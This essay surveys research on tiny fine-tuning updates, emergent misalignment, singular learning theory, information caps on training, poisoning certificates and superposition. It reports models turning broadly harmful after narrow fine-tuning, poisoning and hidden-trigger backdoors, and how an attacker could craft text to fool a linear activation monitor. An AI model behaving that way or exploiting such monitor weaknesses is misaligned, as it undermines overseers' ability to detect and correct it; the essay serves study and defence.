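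Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to fine-tuning in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). Their starting point θ₀ was a pretrained language model, and they found that larger pretrained models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension on new tasks. The measurement is relative to that starting point, because it counts only the parameters that must be trained to get from the pretrained model to good performance on the task, and leaves out what the model learned in pretraining.

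### Thirteen trainable parameters

Random directions are rarely the best ones, so later methods choose directions using the network's own structure. LoRA's smallest setting is rank 1, where the update to a table W is the product of one column and one row. This still takes one number for every row and column of W. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that this adds up to at least 3 million trainable parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The paper's own method, TinyLoRA, can reduce this to a single parameter.

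It relies on the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how strongly the input points along one direction, multiplies the result by a scale factor, and produces an output along another direction. TinyLoRA takes the r pieces with the largest scale factors and trains a few numbers that remix them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The calculation runs from right to left. Vᵀ measures the input along r directions, the bracket mixes the r measurements, Σ applies the scale factors, and U turns the results into output directions. Each P is a fixed r by r table of random numbers, so training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 because larger values made performance worse.

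For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192, and TinyLoRA adjusts as few as one. Several tables can also share the same trainable numbers. A Llama 3 model with 80 layers has seven tables per layer that LoRA normally adapts, or 560 in total. If they all share a single number, v₁, the whole network has one trainable parameter.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They report an accuracy of 91% with 13 trainable parameters and 95% with 120. The size of the improvement is less clear. They give the untrained model's accuracy as 76%, which would make the gain from training 13 parameters 15 points. But in their results for a second training set-up, the untrained model scores 88.2% and the model with 13 trained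 parameters scores 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. In those results, 76.0% is the score of a smaller untrained model with 3 billion parameters.

Average scores on six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, leave more room for improvement. The last column shows the share of the gain from full fine-tuning that each version achieves.

| Trainable parameters | Average accuracy | Share of the full gain |
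|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2% | 100% |

The scores in the first and last rows come from earlier work by another group, so the shares are approximate. The 3-billion-parameter model needed more trainable parameters for the same effect. It reached 29% of its full gain with 16 parameters and 80% with 252.

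Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% accuracy on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to absorb more information than in reinforcement learning. To reproduce a written solution, it has to match every token, including wording irrelevant to the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the only new information about the task is whether each of the model's own answers is right. They sampled four answers per problem, and each provides at most one bit, so the model receives at most four bits per problem.

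Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text, which is too little to hold a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already contain the knowledge it needs, and that training only changes its style, for example by making it write longer answers. This would fit the finding that larger models need smaller updates. Qwen models also needed only about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They tested only mathematics, so the same numbers may not hold for skills that the base model lacks.

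### Small updates with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small update to a pretrained model does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, so the size of an update is not enough to establish that it is safe. An update works somewhat like a page number, which can be very short whatever is on the page.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. In 2025 Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with much smaller updates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that the effect persists even with a single rank-1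 LoRA update.

A rank-1 update to a weight matrix adds a vector along a single output direction, in proportion to how strongly the input points along a single input direction. The update has thousands of trainable numbers, but they only set those two directions. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different data ended up with similar internal directions for misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the rank-1 result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another language model scored the answers, and the share rated misaligned rose sharply soon after training began. A standard test with openly harmful requests showed no strong change, so a review based only on such requests could have missed the problem.

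Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent protection against misalignment depended on a superficial feature of the data, the length of the answers. About 40 examples of safe advice appeared to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round could misalign the model again.

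*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that small updates draw on what the base model already contains. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with LoRA updates of different ranks, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The rate fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. It was about 0.3% when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

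Their explanation is that a rank-1 update has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Strengthening the model's existing tendency towards general misbehaviour is easier, and also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. A larger update has room for a narrow solution. In support, Drake and Eberstadt detected the internal direction for misalignment in the base model, before its developers had trained it to follow instructions. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's activations on a prompt before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to that prompt would be afterwards.

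Low rank does not always make misalignment worse, however. Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned all the parameters of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. The effect of rank depends on the model and the data, and nobody has a formula that predicts it.

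The percentages from different papers are also hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues point out that measured rates depend on the choice of questions, the model that scores the answers and the cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested 8 models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

None of this contradicts the compression bounds, which are tighter for shorter updates but apply only to the training distribution. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, such a bound could hold on coding requests while the model gives harmful answers to other questions, which the bound does not cover.

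### When many settings give the same function

Intrinsic dimension is the number of free parameters training needs to reach a solution. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the solution and measures how precisely its parameters have to be set.

In classical statistics, a model with d parameters has complexity d/2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this is correct for regular models. In a regular model, every setting of the parameters gives a different function, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and statisticians call such models singular. For example, if all the weights leaving a unit are zero, the weights entering it can take any values without affecting the output.

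Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a measure of complexity that works for both kinds of model. Choose a small tolerance ε and find all the parameter settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that usually matters less than λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings are almost as good as the solution. For a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1.

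The simplest singular example has two parameters. Let the model be f(x) = w₁w₂x, and suppose the correct output is always zero. If x² averages 1, the average squared error is

L = w₁²w₂²

The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the solutions form a cross along the two axes. To find λ at the centre, let both parameters range from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| is below s, where s = √ε. By symmetry it is enough to look at positive values. If w₁ is less than s, every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of s. If w₁ is larger, w₂ must be below s/w₁, and adding up these widths from w₁ = s to w₁ = 1 gives s × ln(1/s). The share of all settings that qualify is therefore

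s + s ln(1/s) = √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The exponent of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because of the logarithm. Counting parameters would have given λ = 1.

A regular model with the loss w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1. With ε = 0.0001, 0.008% of its settings are within the tolerance, compared with 5.6% for the singular model. If the tolerance becomes four times stricter, the regular model's share falls to a quarter of its previous value, while the singular model's falls to a little over half (3.1%).

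For many simple models, λ is half the intrinsic dimension. The example with 1,000 parameters and two constraints has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, is an exception. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because almost any straight line through the plane crosses one of the axes, where the loss is zero. But its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2, because λ also depends on how flat the loss is near its minimum, which intrinsic dimension does not measure.

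The coefficient λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved. A regular model with a million parameters needs 500,000 more bits, whereas a singular model of the same size with λ = 1,000 needs only about 1,000.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings. After n examples, it multiplies the probability of each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

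To compare two regions of parameter space, add up the unscaled weights in each. The negative logarithm of a region's total is its free energy F, and the region with the lower free energy has more posterior probability. For a region around a solution w*, Watanabe's central result is

F ≈ n × L(w*) + λ ln n

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data. The second comes from the volume law. After n examples, a setting keeps a substantial weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These settings occupy a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ ln n. The approximation leaves out terms that grow more slowly.

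Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complex one has λ = 50 but a loss 0.02 lower. With n examples, the difference in fit favours the complex solution by 0.02n, and the difference in complexity favours the simple one by 40 ln n. At 10,000 examples these terms are 200 and 368, so the simple solution has nearly all the posterior probability. At 30,000 they are 600 and 412, and the complex solution has nearly all of it. The change happens at about 19,800 examples, and is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on the difference between the two terms. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares this change to a phase transition in physics, such as boiling.

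*Patterning* (2026) describes λ, a measure of complexity, as the quantity that determines which of two solutions the posterior favours when their losses are equal. With 10,000 examples, if one solution's λ is lower by 1, the posterior favours it by odds of roughly 10,000 to 1.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Even if the training data describe the intended behaviour perfectly, that behaviour may be complex, and a simpler solution might fit the data slightly less well and behave dangerously in new situations. The free-energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner can prefer the dangerous solution until it has seen enough data. If the two solutions fit the data equally well, more data from the same distribution will not correct the preference, and tests on that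 distribution will not reveal the difference.

The coefficient also affects how well a learner predicts new data. In Watanabe's theory, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n when n is large. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so with a million parameters and 10 million examples the excess is 0.05. If λ is only 1,000, the excess for the same number of examples is 0.0001. This helps explain why networks with very many parameters can still generalize. But λ/n is an average for a Bayesian learner with a very large sample, whereas a compression bound holds with a stated probability for a particular model and a finite sample.

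### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

No one can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by disturbing the trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of nearby settings − loss of the trained network)

The nearby settings have to come from a particular distribution. To sample from it, a program starts at the trained parameters w* and takes many small steps, recording the loss along the way. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, a pull back towards w*, and random noise to explore other settings. If the loss barely rises during this process, many settings are nearly as good as w* and the estimate is low.

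With a million examples, n / ln n is about 72,400. If the average loss is 0.105 and the trained network's loss is 0.100, the estimate is 0.005 × 72,400 = 362, the same as for a regular model with 724 parameters.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row without any non-linear functions. These are the most realistic networks for which mathematicians have worked out the true coefficient. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters.

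Lau and colleagues then estimated λ for ResNet18, an image-recognition network. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each parameter change over to the next step) all gave lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on test images. Most of these networks had a training loss near zero, so the training loss could not have distinguished between them. The result is a correlation across training settings. Lau and colleagues caution that they do not know the true values of λ for ResNet18, and they recommend comparing estimates only between similar models.

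Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked λ while training a toy model and saw the loss fall in steps while λ rose in steps, as the trade-off in the free-energy formula suggests. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to small language models. According to Lau and colleagues, the paper used λ to detect transitions as the models developed in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in a text. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that such models usually learn first which words tend to follow each other, then longer sequences, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets.

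Some evidence also links λ to compression in larger language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared estimates of λ with how well the Pythia models withstood rounding of their parameters and other kinds of compression. The two were closely correlated, in some cases linearly. The paper also proves that a code exists whose extra length, for large samples, depends on λ. This supports reading λ as a measure of how much information a network contains. However, an estimate of λ is not enough to calculate a compression bound, which requires the length of an actual description under a code fixed in advance.

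### Objections to the local learning coefficient

The estimate depends on the sampler's step size, the number of steps, and the strength of the pull towards w*. A weak pull may let the parameters drift to a different solution, and too few steps may leave much of the neighbourhood unexplored. The formula also assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss. If training stopped before reaching one, the sampler may find parameters with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate could be negative, which is impossible for the true λ.

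Defenders can point to the accurate results for deep linear networks, and can use the same sampler settings for every model they compare. This is a reasonable answer for comparing versions of one network, but a weaker one for a safety test that would pass or fail a model based on λ, because the true values for non-linear networks at that scale aren't known and so can't be used for calibration.

A more fundamental problem is that developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning. This method adjusts the parameters step by step on small batches of data, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it does not necessarily find the settings with the highest posterior probability. The formula is also an approximation that assumes unlimited data. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024), Watanabe himself notes that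 even a huge training set is far from infinite for a deep network.

Hoogland replies that the Bayesian theory is a simplified model of training, and that researchers should check its predictions on networks trained in the usual way. On this view, the stepwise changes in λ and the ResNet18 results are encouraging evidence that the theory identifies a useful quantity. They do not establish that the free-energy formula determines which solution gradient descent reaches. The argument that training may favour a simple but dangerous solution depends on that stronger claim.

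The biggest gap for safety is the lack of evidence that λ predicts harmful behaviour. AISI lists as a research problem whether measuring λ during training could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. Experience with emergent misalignment gives some reason for caution about such signals. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in a rank-1 update during training. Rao and colleagues saw a sudden change of direction in their rank-1 update during the first round of training, but not in later rounds, and such changes did not consistently match changes in the model's behaviour. They did not measure λ, so their result is not direct evidence against it.

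Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the research is still necessary because models with identical test results can differ internally in ways that matter later. That is a good reason to look for measures beyond test performance, but λ alone cannot identify the safe model. Because λ is a single number for the whole network, two networks with the same λ may have learned entirely different things. A low λ would not show that a model is safe either, since the dangerous solution in their example is the simpler one.

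## Limiting what the training data can put into a model

Developers can decide before training how much information the model may take from the data, whereas description lengths and local learning coefficients measure a model after training. If only ten bits pass from the data to the model, training can produce at most 1,024 models. The model can therefore fit few chance patterns in the sample, and nobody can recover more than ten bits about the data by studying it.

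### Mutual information

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turned this idea into a bound. Let S be a training set of s examples and W the model that training returns. The mutual information I(S;W) is the average amount by which seeing W reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero if training ignores the data, and at most b bits if training can return only 2^b models. For a loss between 0 and 1, with I(S;W) in nats,

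average gap between true and training error ≤ √( I(S;W) / 2s )

The proof compares a model's error on its training set with its error on an independent sample from the same distribution. On the independent sample, the expected gap between the model's error and its error on the whole distribution is zero. On the training set the gap can be larger, but the mutual information between the model and the data limits its size. If that information is at most 66 bits (about 45.7 nats), the average gap with 10,000 examples is at most 4.8 percentage points.

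This is an average over possible training sets, so training could still overfit badly now and then. Xu and Raginsky also prove a version that holds with a stated probability, but it needs many more examples. With the same 45.7 nats, it takes about 735,000 examples to keep the gap within 5 points at 95% confidence.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows I(S;W) for an ordinary network, because it depends on the unknown input distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that I(S;W) tends to infinity when training is deterministic and both the data and the parameters are continuous, which makes the bound vacuous. Rounding the parameters makes I(S;W) finite, though it can still be as large as the information in the whole training set. Adding random noise during training reduces it. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization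 Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) uses the information that the model carries about each example separately, which gives a tighter bound that is easier to estimate. Estimating this information still doesn't prove a guarantee, but a hard cap on the number of bits makes the estimate unnecessary.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example instead of the total. Take two training sets that differ in one example. A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set of models O,

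P[ training on the first set gives a model in O ] ≤ e^ε × P[ training on the second set gives a model in O ] + δ

Here ε and δ measure privacy loss, not error tolerance or confidence. When both are small, an observer can hardly tell from the model whether any particular person's record was in the training data.

The same property limits overfitting. If one training example is replaced with a fresh one and the model is retrained, the old example is now new to the model, but the model's expected loss on it can change only slightly. For losses between 0 and 1, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that expected true loss exceeds expected training loss by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. With a negligible δ, this limit is 0.051 at ε = 0.05. It passes 1, the largest possible gap, once ε exceeds about 0.69, so this simple bound is vacuous at ε = 8, a value used in the language-model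 experiments below.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) distinguish short outputs from private ones in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A single bit can reveal whether a named patient has a disease, while a private procedure may release a very long output. The paper relates the two properties through max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the probability of any particular data set. Low max-information limits overfitting, no matter how the procedure achieves it.

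Dwork and colleagues applied this to the reuse of test sets. Their method compares a submitted model's training and test scores. If the scores agree, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer gets the test score with noise added. Each reply reveals little about the test set, so developers can check a very large number of models on it, provided that few of those models overfit.

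### Training on comparisons alone

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, built a hard cap into the training of language models. Their method, BBoxER, starts from a model that developers have already trained and improves it with a black-box optimizer, a program that proposes changes and never sees gradients. In one of the simplest versions, each step goes as follows:

1. The optimizer draws random numbers and uses them to scale some of the best model's parameters slightly up or down.
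2. The computer runs this candidate on the whole training set and checks whether it gets more answers right than the best model so far.
3. The optimizer receives only the result of that comparison, which is one bit. If the candidate won, it becomes the new best model and the optimizer doubles the size of its random changes. If it lost, the optimizer makes its changes about 16% smaller.

After b steps, BBoxER returns the best model. Anyone with the original model, the random seed and the list of b results could rebuild the final model without the data. So for a fixed seed, at most 2^b final models are possible, however many parameters the optimizer adjusts (Labiad and colleagues adjusted up to 266,240).

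The earlier description-length bound therefore applies, with a description of b bits. Counting gaps in both directions, the chance that training error and true error differ by more than t for any of the 2^b models is at most 2^b × 2e^(−2st²). Keeping that chance below δ requires

b ≤ (2st² + ln δ) / ln 2 − 1

With 10,000 examples, a gap of 5 points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 66.8, so BBoxER can make at most 66 two-way comparisons. This limit increases linearly with the number of examples and quadratically with the gap. With a gap of one point, 10,000 examples allow no comparisons.

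### Gains and leaks

The main experiments used GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Over five runs, 150 steps raised test accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5 for its instruction-tuned version and 2.9 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With 300 steps, the gains were 1.7, 1.3 and 3.6 points. The largest gain, 7.1 points, came from a single run of another variant. Accuracy on unrelated tests mostly stayed about the same.

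These gains are smaller than the gap the bound permits. At one bit per step, for 150 steps on 7,473 examples, the bound allows training accuracy and true accuracy to differ by up to 8.5 points at 95% confidence, so it cannot show on its own that the model improved. The evidence for improvement is the test-set results, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.7 points for a single model, and the consistency of the gains across runs.

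Labiad and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a given example was in the training set, on 500 training problems and 500 test problems. The attack score in the table is the probability that the attack rates a random training problem as more likely to be from the training set than a random test problem, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column comes from the formulas above.

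| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Accuracy gain (points) | Attack score | Gap allowed at 95% confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5 passes over the data | 7.88 | 0.797 | No bound |
| Fine-tuning, 2 passes | 3.79 | 0.608 | No bound |
| Differentially private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 2.05 | 0.540 | Vacuous, even on average |
| BBoxER, 150 steps | 0.15 | 0.515 | 8.5 |
| BBoxER, 300 steps | 1.97 | 0.499 | 11.9 |
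| BBoxER, 1,200 steps | 3.87 | 0.505 | 23.6 |

At similar accuracy, BBoxER clearly leaks less than ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage over private fine-tuning is less certain, because with 1,000 problems a score of 0.54 is only about two standard errors from guessing. However, BBoxER changed the model's loss on the training answers by only 0.004 on average after 300 steps, compared with 0.217 for private fine-tuning. The 1,200-step run matched two passes of fine-tuning, but the generalization bound is very loose at that budget. The bound may be even looser because the optimizer in these runs, D-CMA, compares candidates in batches, and versions that use each batch's full ranking take in more than one bit per step.

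The formal guarantee against extraction is a counting argument. Suppose the training set could have been any of n data sets, and training takes at most b bits of information from it. If n is larger than 2^b, at least two of the data sets lead to the same final model, so no method can always identify which one was used. Labiad and colleagues note that *War and Peace* contains more than 20 million bits, far more than a few hundred comparisons could convey.

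This cap rules out recovering a whole data set but not a short secret. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, which would fit into 66 comparisons. The counting argument does not show that such a leak is likely. Labiad and colleagues accept that their limit on one example's influence is too weak to count as differential privacy.

### Corrupted examples

In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters training examples in order to change the resulting model. Labiad and colleagues analyse a version of BBoxER in which each of the s examples votes for one of the two models in a comparison. An attacker who controls m votes can reverse the result only if the honest count is within m of a tie, which leaves 2m + 1 possible counts. When the votes are independent, the probability of any exact count is at most a constant divided by √s. Adding this up over b comparisons gives their theorem:

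P(the final model changes) ≤ b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

For one corrupted example and 66 comparisons, the limit is 0.79 with 10,000 examples and 0.08 with a million.

Both figures appear to be too low by a factor of two. The proof puts the probability of any exact count at no more than 1/√(2πs). For two fair votes this gives 0.28, but the probability of a tie is 0.5. Doubling the limit corrects the error. The limit is then 1.58 for 10,000 examples, which is vacuous, and 0.16 for a million. It reaches 1 when nine examples in a million are corrupted.

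The theorem also assumes that the votes in each comparison are independent draws. This is reasonable if a company asks new users to choose between two versions each time. On a fixed training set, the votes may not be independent, because earlier votes by the same examples help determine which candidates come later. Two nearly identical models will also tie on most mathematics problems. Only the remaining problems decide the comparison, so the effective s may be much smaller than the size of the training set.

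### Voting among models trained on separate data

Other defences guarantee that a particular output will not change, without making assumptions about the honest data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote among them. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so an attacker who adds an example cannot move the others. The guarantee also requires training to be deterministic.

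Inserting or deleting one example then changes at most one vote, which narrows the leading label's margin by at most two. If 35 of 50 classifiers vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and the other five vote for other labels, an attacker needs at least 13 insertions or deletions to change the answer (altering an example counts as two). The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the training procedure. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the original answer may be wrong.

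The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for image classification. The last column is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Classifiers | Accuracy without attack | Tolerated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
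| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

With k classifiers, no certificate can exceed k/2. Using more classifiers raises this limit but leaves each with less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 classifiers made both accuracy and robustness worse. The loss is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels. In that setting, 1,000 classifiers reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while tolerating 392 changed labels.

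*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by letting the classifiers' training sets overlap in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, voting among classifiers that learn this efficiently is already within a constant factor of optimal, and there may be little room for improvement. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that voting defends against hidden triggers too, as long as they work only because of poisoned training data.

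Text is harder to certify because each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on every token and certifies two properties. Stability means that the attacker cannot change the output, and validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 60 models vote for one token, 31 for a second and 9 for a harmful one. An attacker can make the second token win by changing 15 votes, but must change 26 to make the harmful one win. Certifying only stability would therefore understate the protection against the harmful token.

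With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's calls to external tools remain valid when an attacker modifies up to 0.5% of the data. In models trained on human preferences, they certified stability for 8 tokens. In practical tests, splitting and voting reduced the success rate of attacks that plant hidden triggers from 40–48% to below 6%. But running many models for every token is slow, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model speeds up generation but weakens the guarantees.

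### The cost in capability

With both approaches, models learn less from the data than they could. Voting withholds most of the training set from each model, and BBoxER gets only about one bit from a full pass over the data. Each BBoxER step takes about 30 seconds on 16 A100 graphics processors, so 1,200 steps take about ten hours. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved the same gain in two passes over the data. Labiad and colleagues present BBoxER as a light addition to a model that is already good, and it brought almost no improvement on ARC-Challenge, a science test where Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 55%. BBoxER suits cases where the new data are sensitive or untrustworthy and a few points of accuracy are enough.

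A cap on bits, like a cap on trainable parameters, does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes. BBoxER can use one comparison to choose between a harmless candidate and one that has become more willing to help with dangerous requests, and it would keep the second if that candidate solved more mathematics problems.

The caps and certificates for language models also cover only the data used after pretraining. BBoxER does not remove private text that the base model has already memorised. Labiad and colleagues measured changes in loss relative to the base model partly because that model's own training might already be detectable. If all the members of a voting system start from the same base model, one poisoned document in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

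## Reducing a network's activity to readable directions

Limits on training data restrict what a model can learn but do not describe what the trained model does while it answers, so researchers examine its activations. These are the thousands of numbers a language model computes for each token at every layer. Researchers hope to replace them with a short list of concepts, such as "this request is dangerous", that a person or program can check.

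### Features as directions

Researchers first tried to describe networks neuron by neuron. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), this failed because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Larger components such as attention heads have the same problem.

Most current methods look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across all the neurons in a layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activations x are a sum of such patterns:

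x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each aᵢ is the direction for one feature, such as "mentions a cat", and zᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text. For any given text, nearly all the strengths are zero.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that people usually take the hypothesis to include a second claim besides this sum, that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each zᵢ, at least approximately. Every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can recover the feature in a single step.

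There is good evidence that many features work this way. Simple classifiers can read the sentiment of a text or the state of a board game from a model's activations, and adding a vector along a chosen direction can change what a model writes. But the hypothesis does not hold for every feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

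### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, states that any N points can be mapped into a space with a number of dimensions proportional to ln N / ε², while every distance between two points changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Applied to N perpendicular directions, the lemma gives N nearly perpendicular ones in a much smaller space.

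Random directions provide a concrete count. Give each direction d entries and flip a coin to make each entry +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is then an average of d random values of +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, its size exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so a set of N directions with every overlap within ε must exist if

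N ≤ e^(dε²/4)

With 4,096 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions, with every pair within 6 degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the count, to about 780 million.

Superposition is a network's use of more features than it has neurons. It works only if few features are active at once, because the features' directions overlap and the resulting errors add up. If someone reads one feature while 20 others are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with it by up to 0.1, the error could reach 2, twice a full-strength signal. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, most of the errors cancel and a typical error is about 0.07. A monitor that relies on this typical figure has an average-case guarantee, and an attacker could look for texts in which all the errors point the same way.

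Ruling out such texts requires many dimensions. The error stays below 0.5 for every combination of 20 features only if no overlap exceeds 0.025. With a million features, the random construction then needs about 88,000 dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. When k features are active at once, the number of neurons needed for linear reading grows almost as fast as k², while non-linear methods can recover the same features with a number that grows only in proportion to k.

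Computing new features is harder than storing existing ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive a lower limit on the size of networks that compute many logical ANDs at once, such as "mentions a poison and asks for a dose". A thousand input features form 499,500 pairs, so a list of 10,000 such ANDs takes about 189,000 bits to specify. A network design that can compute any such list by changing only its parameters needs at least that many bits of parameters. In general, m output features take about m log m bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² parameters, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

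The table compares these limits, leaving out constant factors. Here m is the number of features, and k is the number active at once.

| Task | Neurons needed | Effect of doubling m |
|---|---|---|
| Store features, read them by any method | k log(m/k) is enough | Adds a fixed number of neurons |
| Store features, read them linearly | Between (k²/log k) × log(m/k) and k² log m | Adds a fixed number of neurons |
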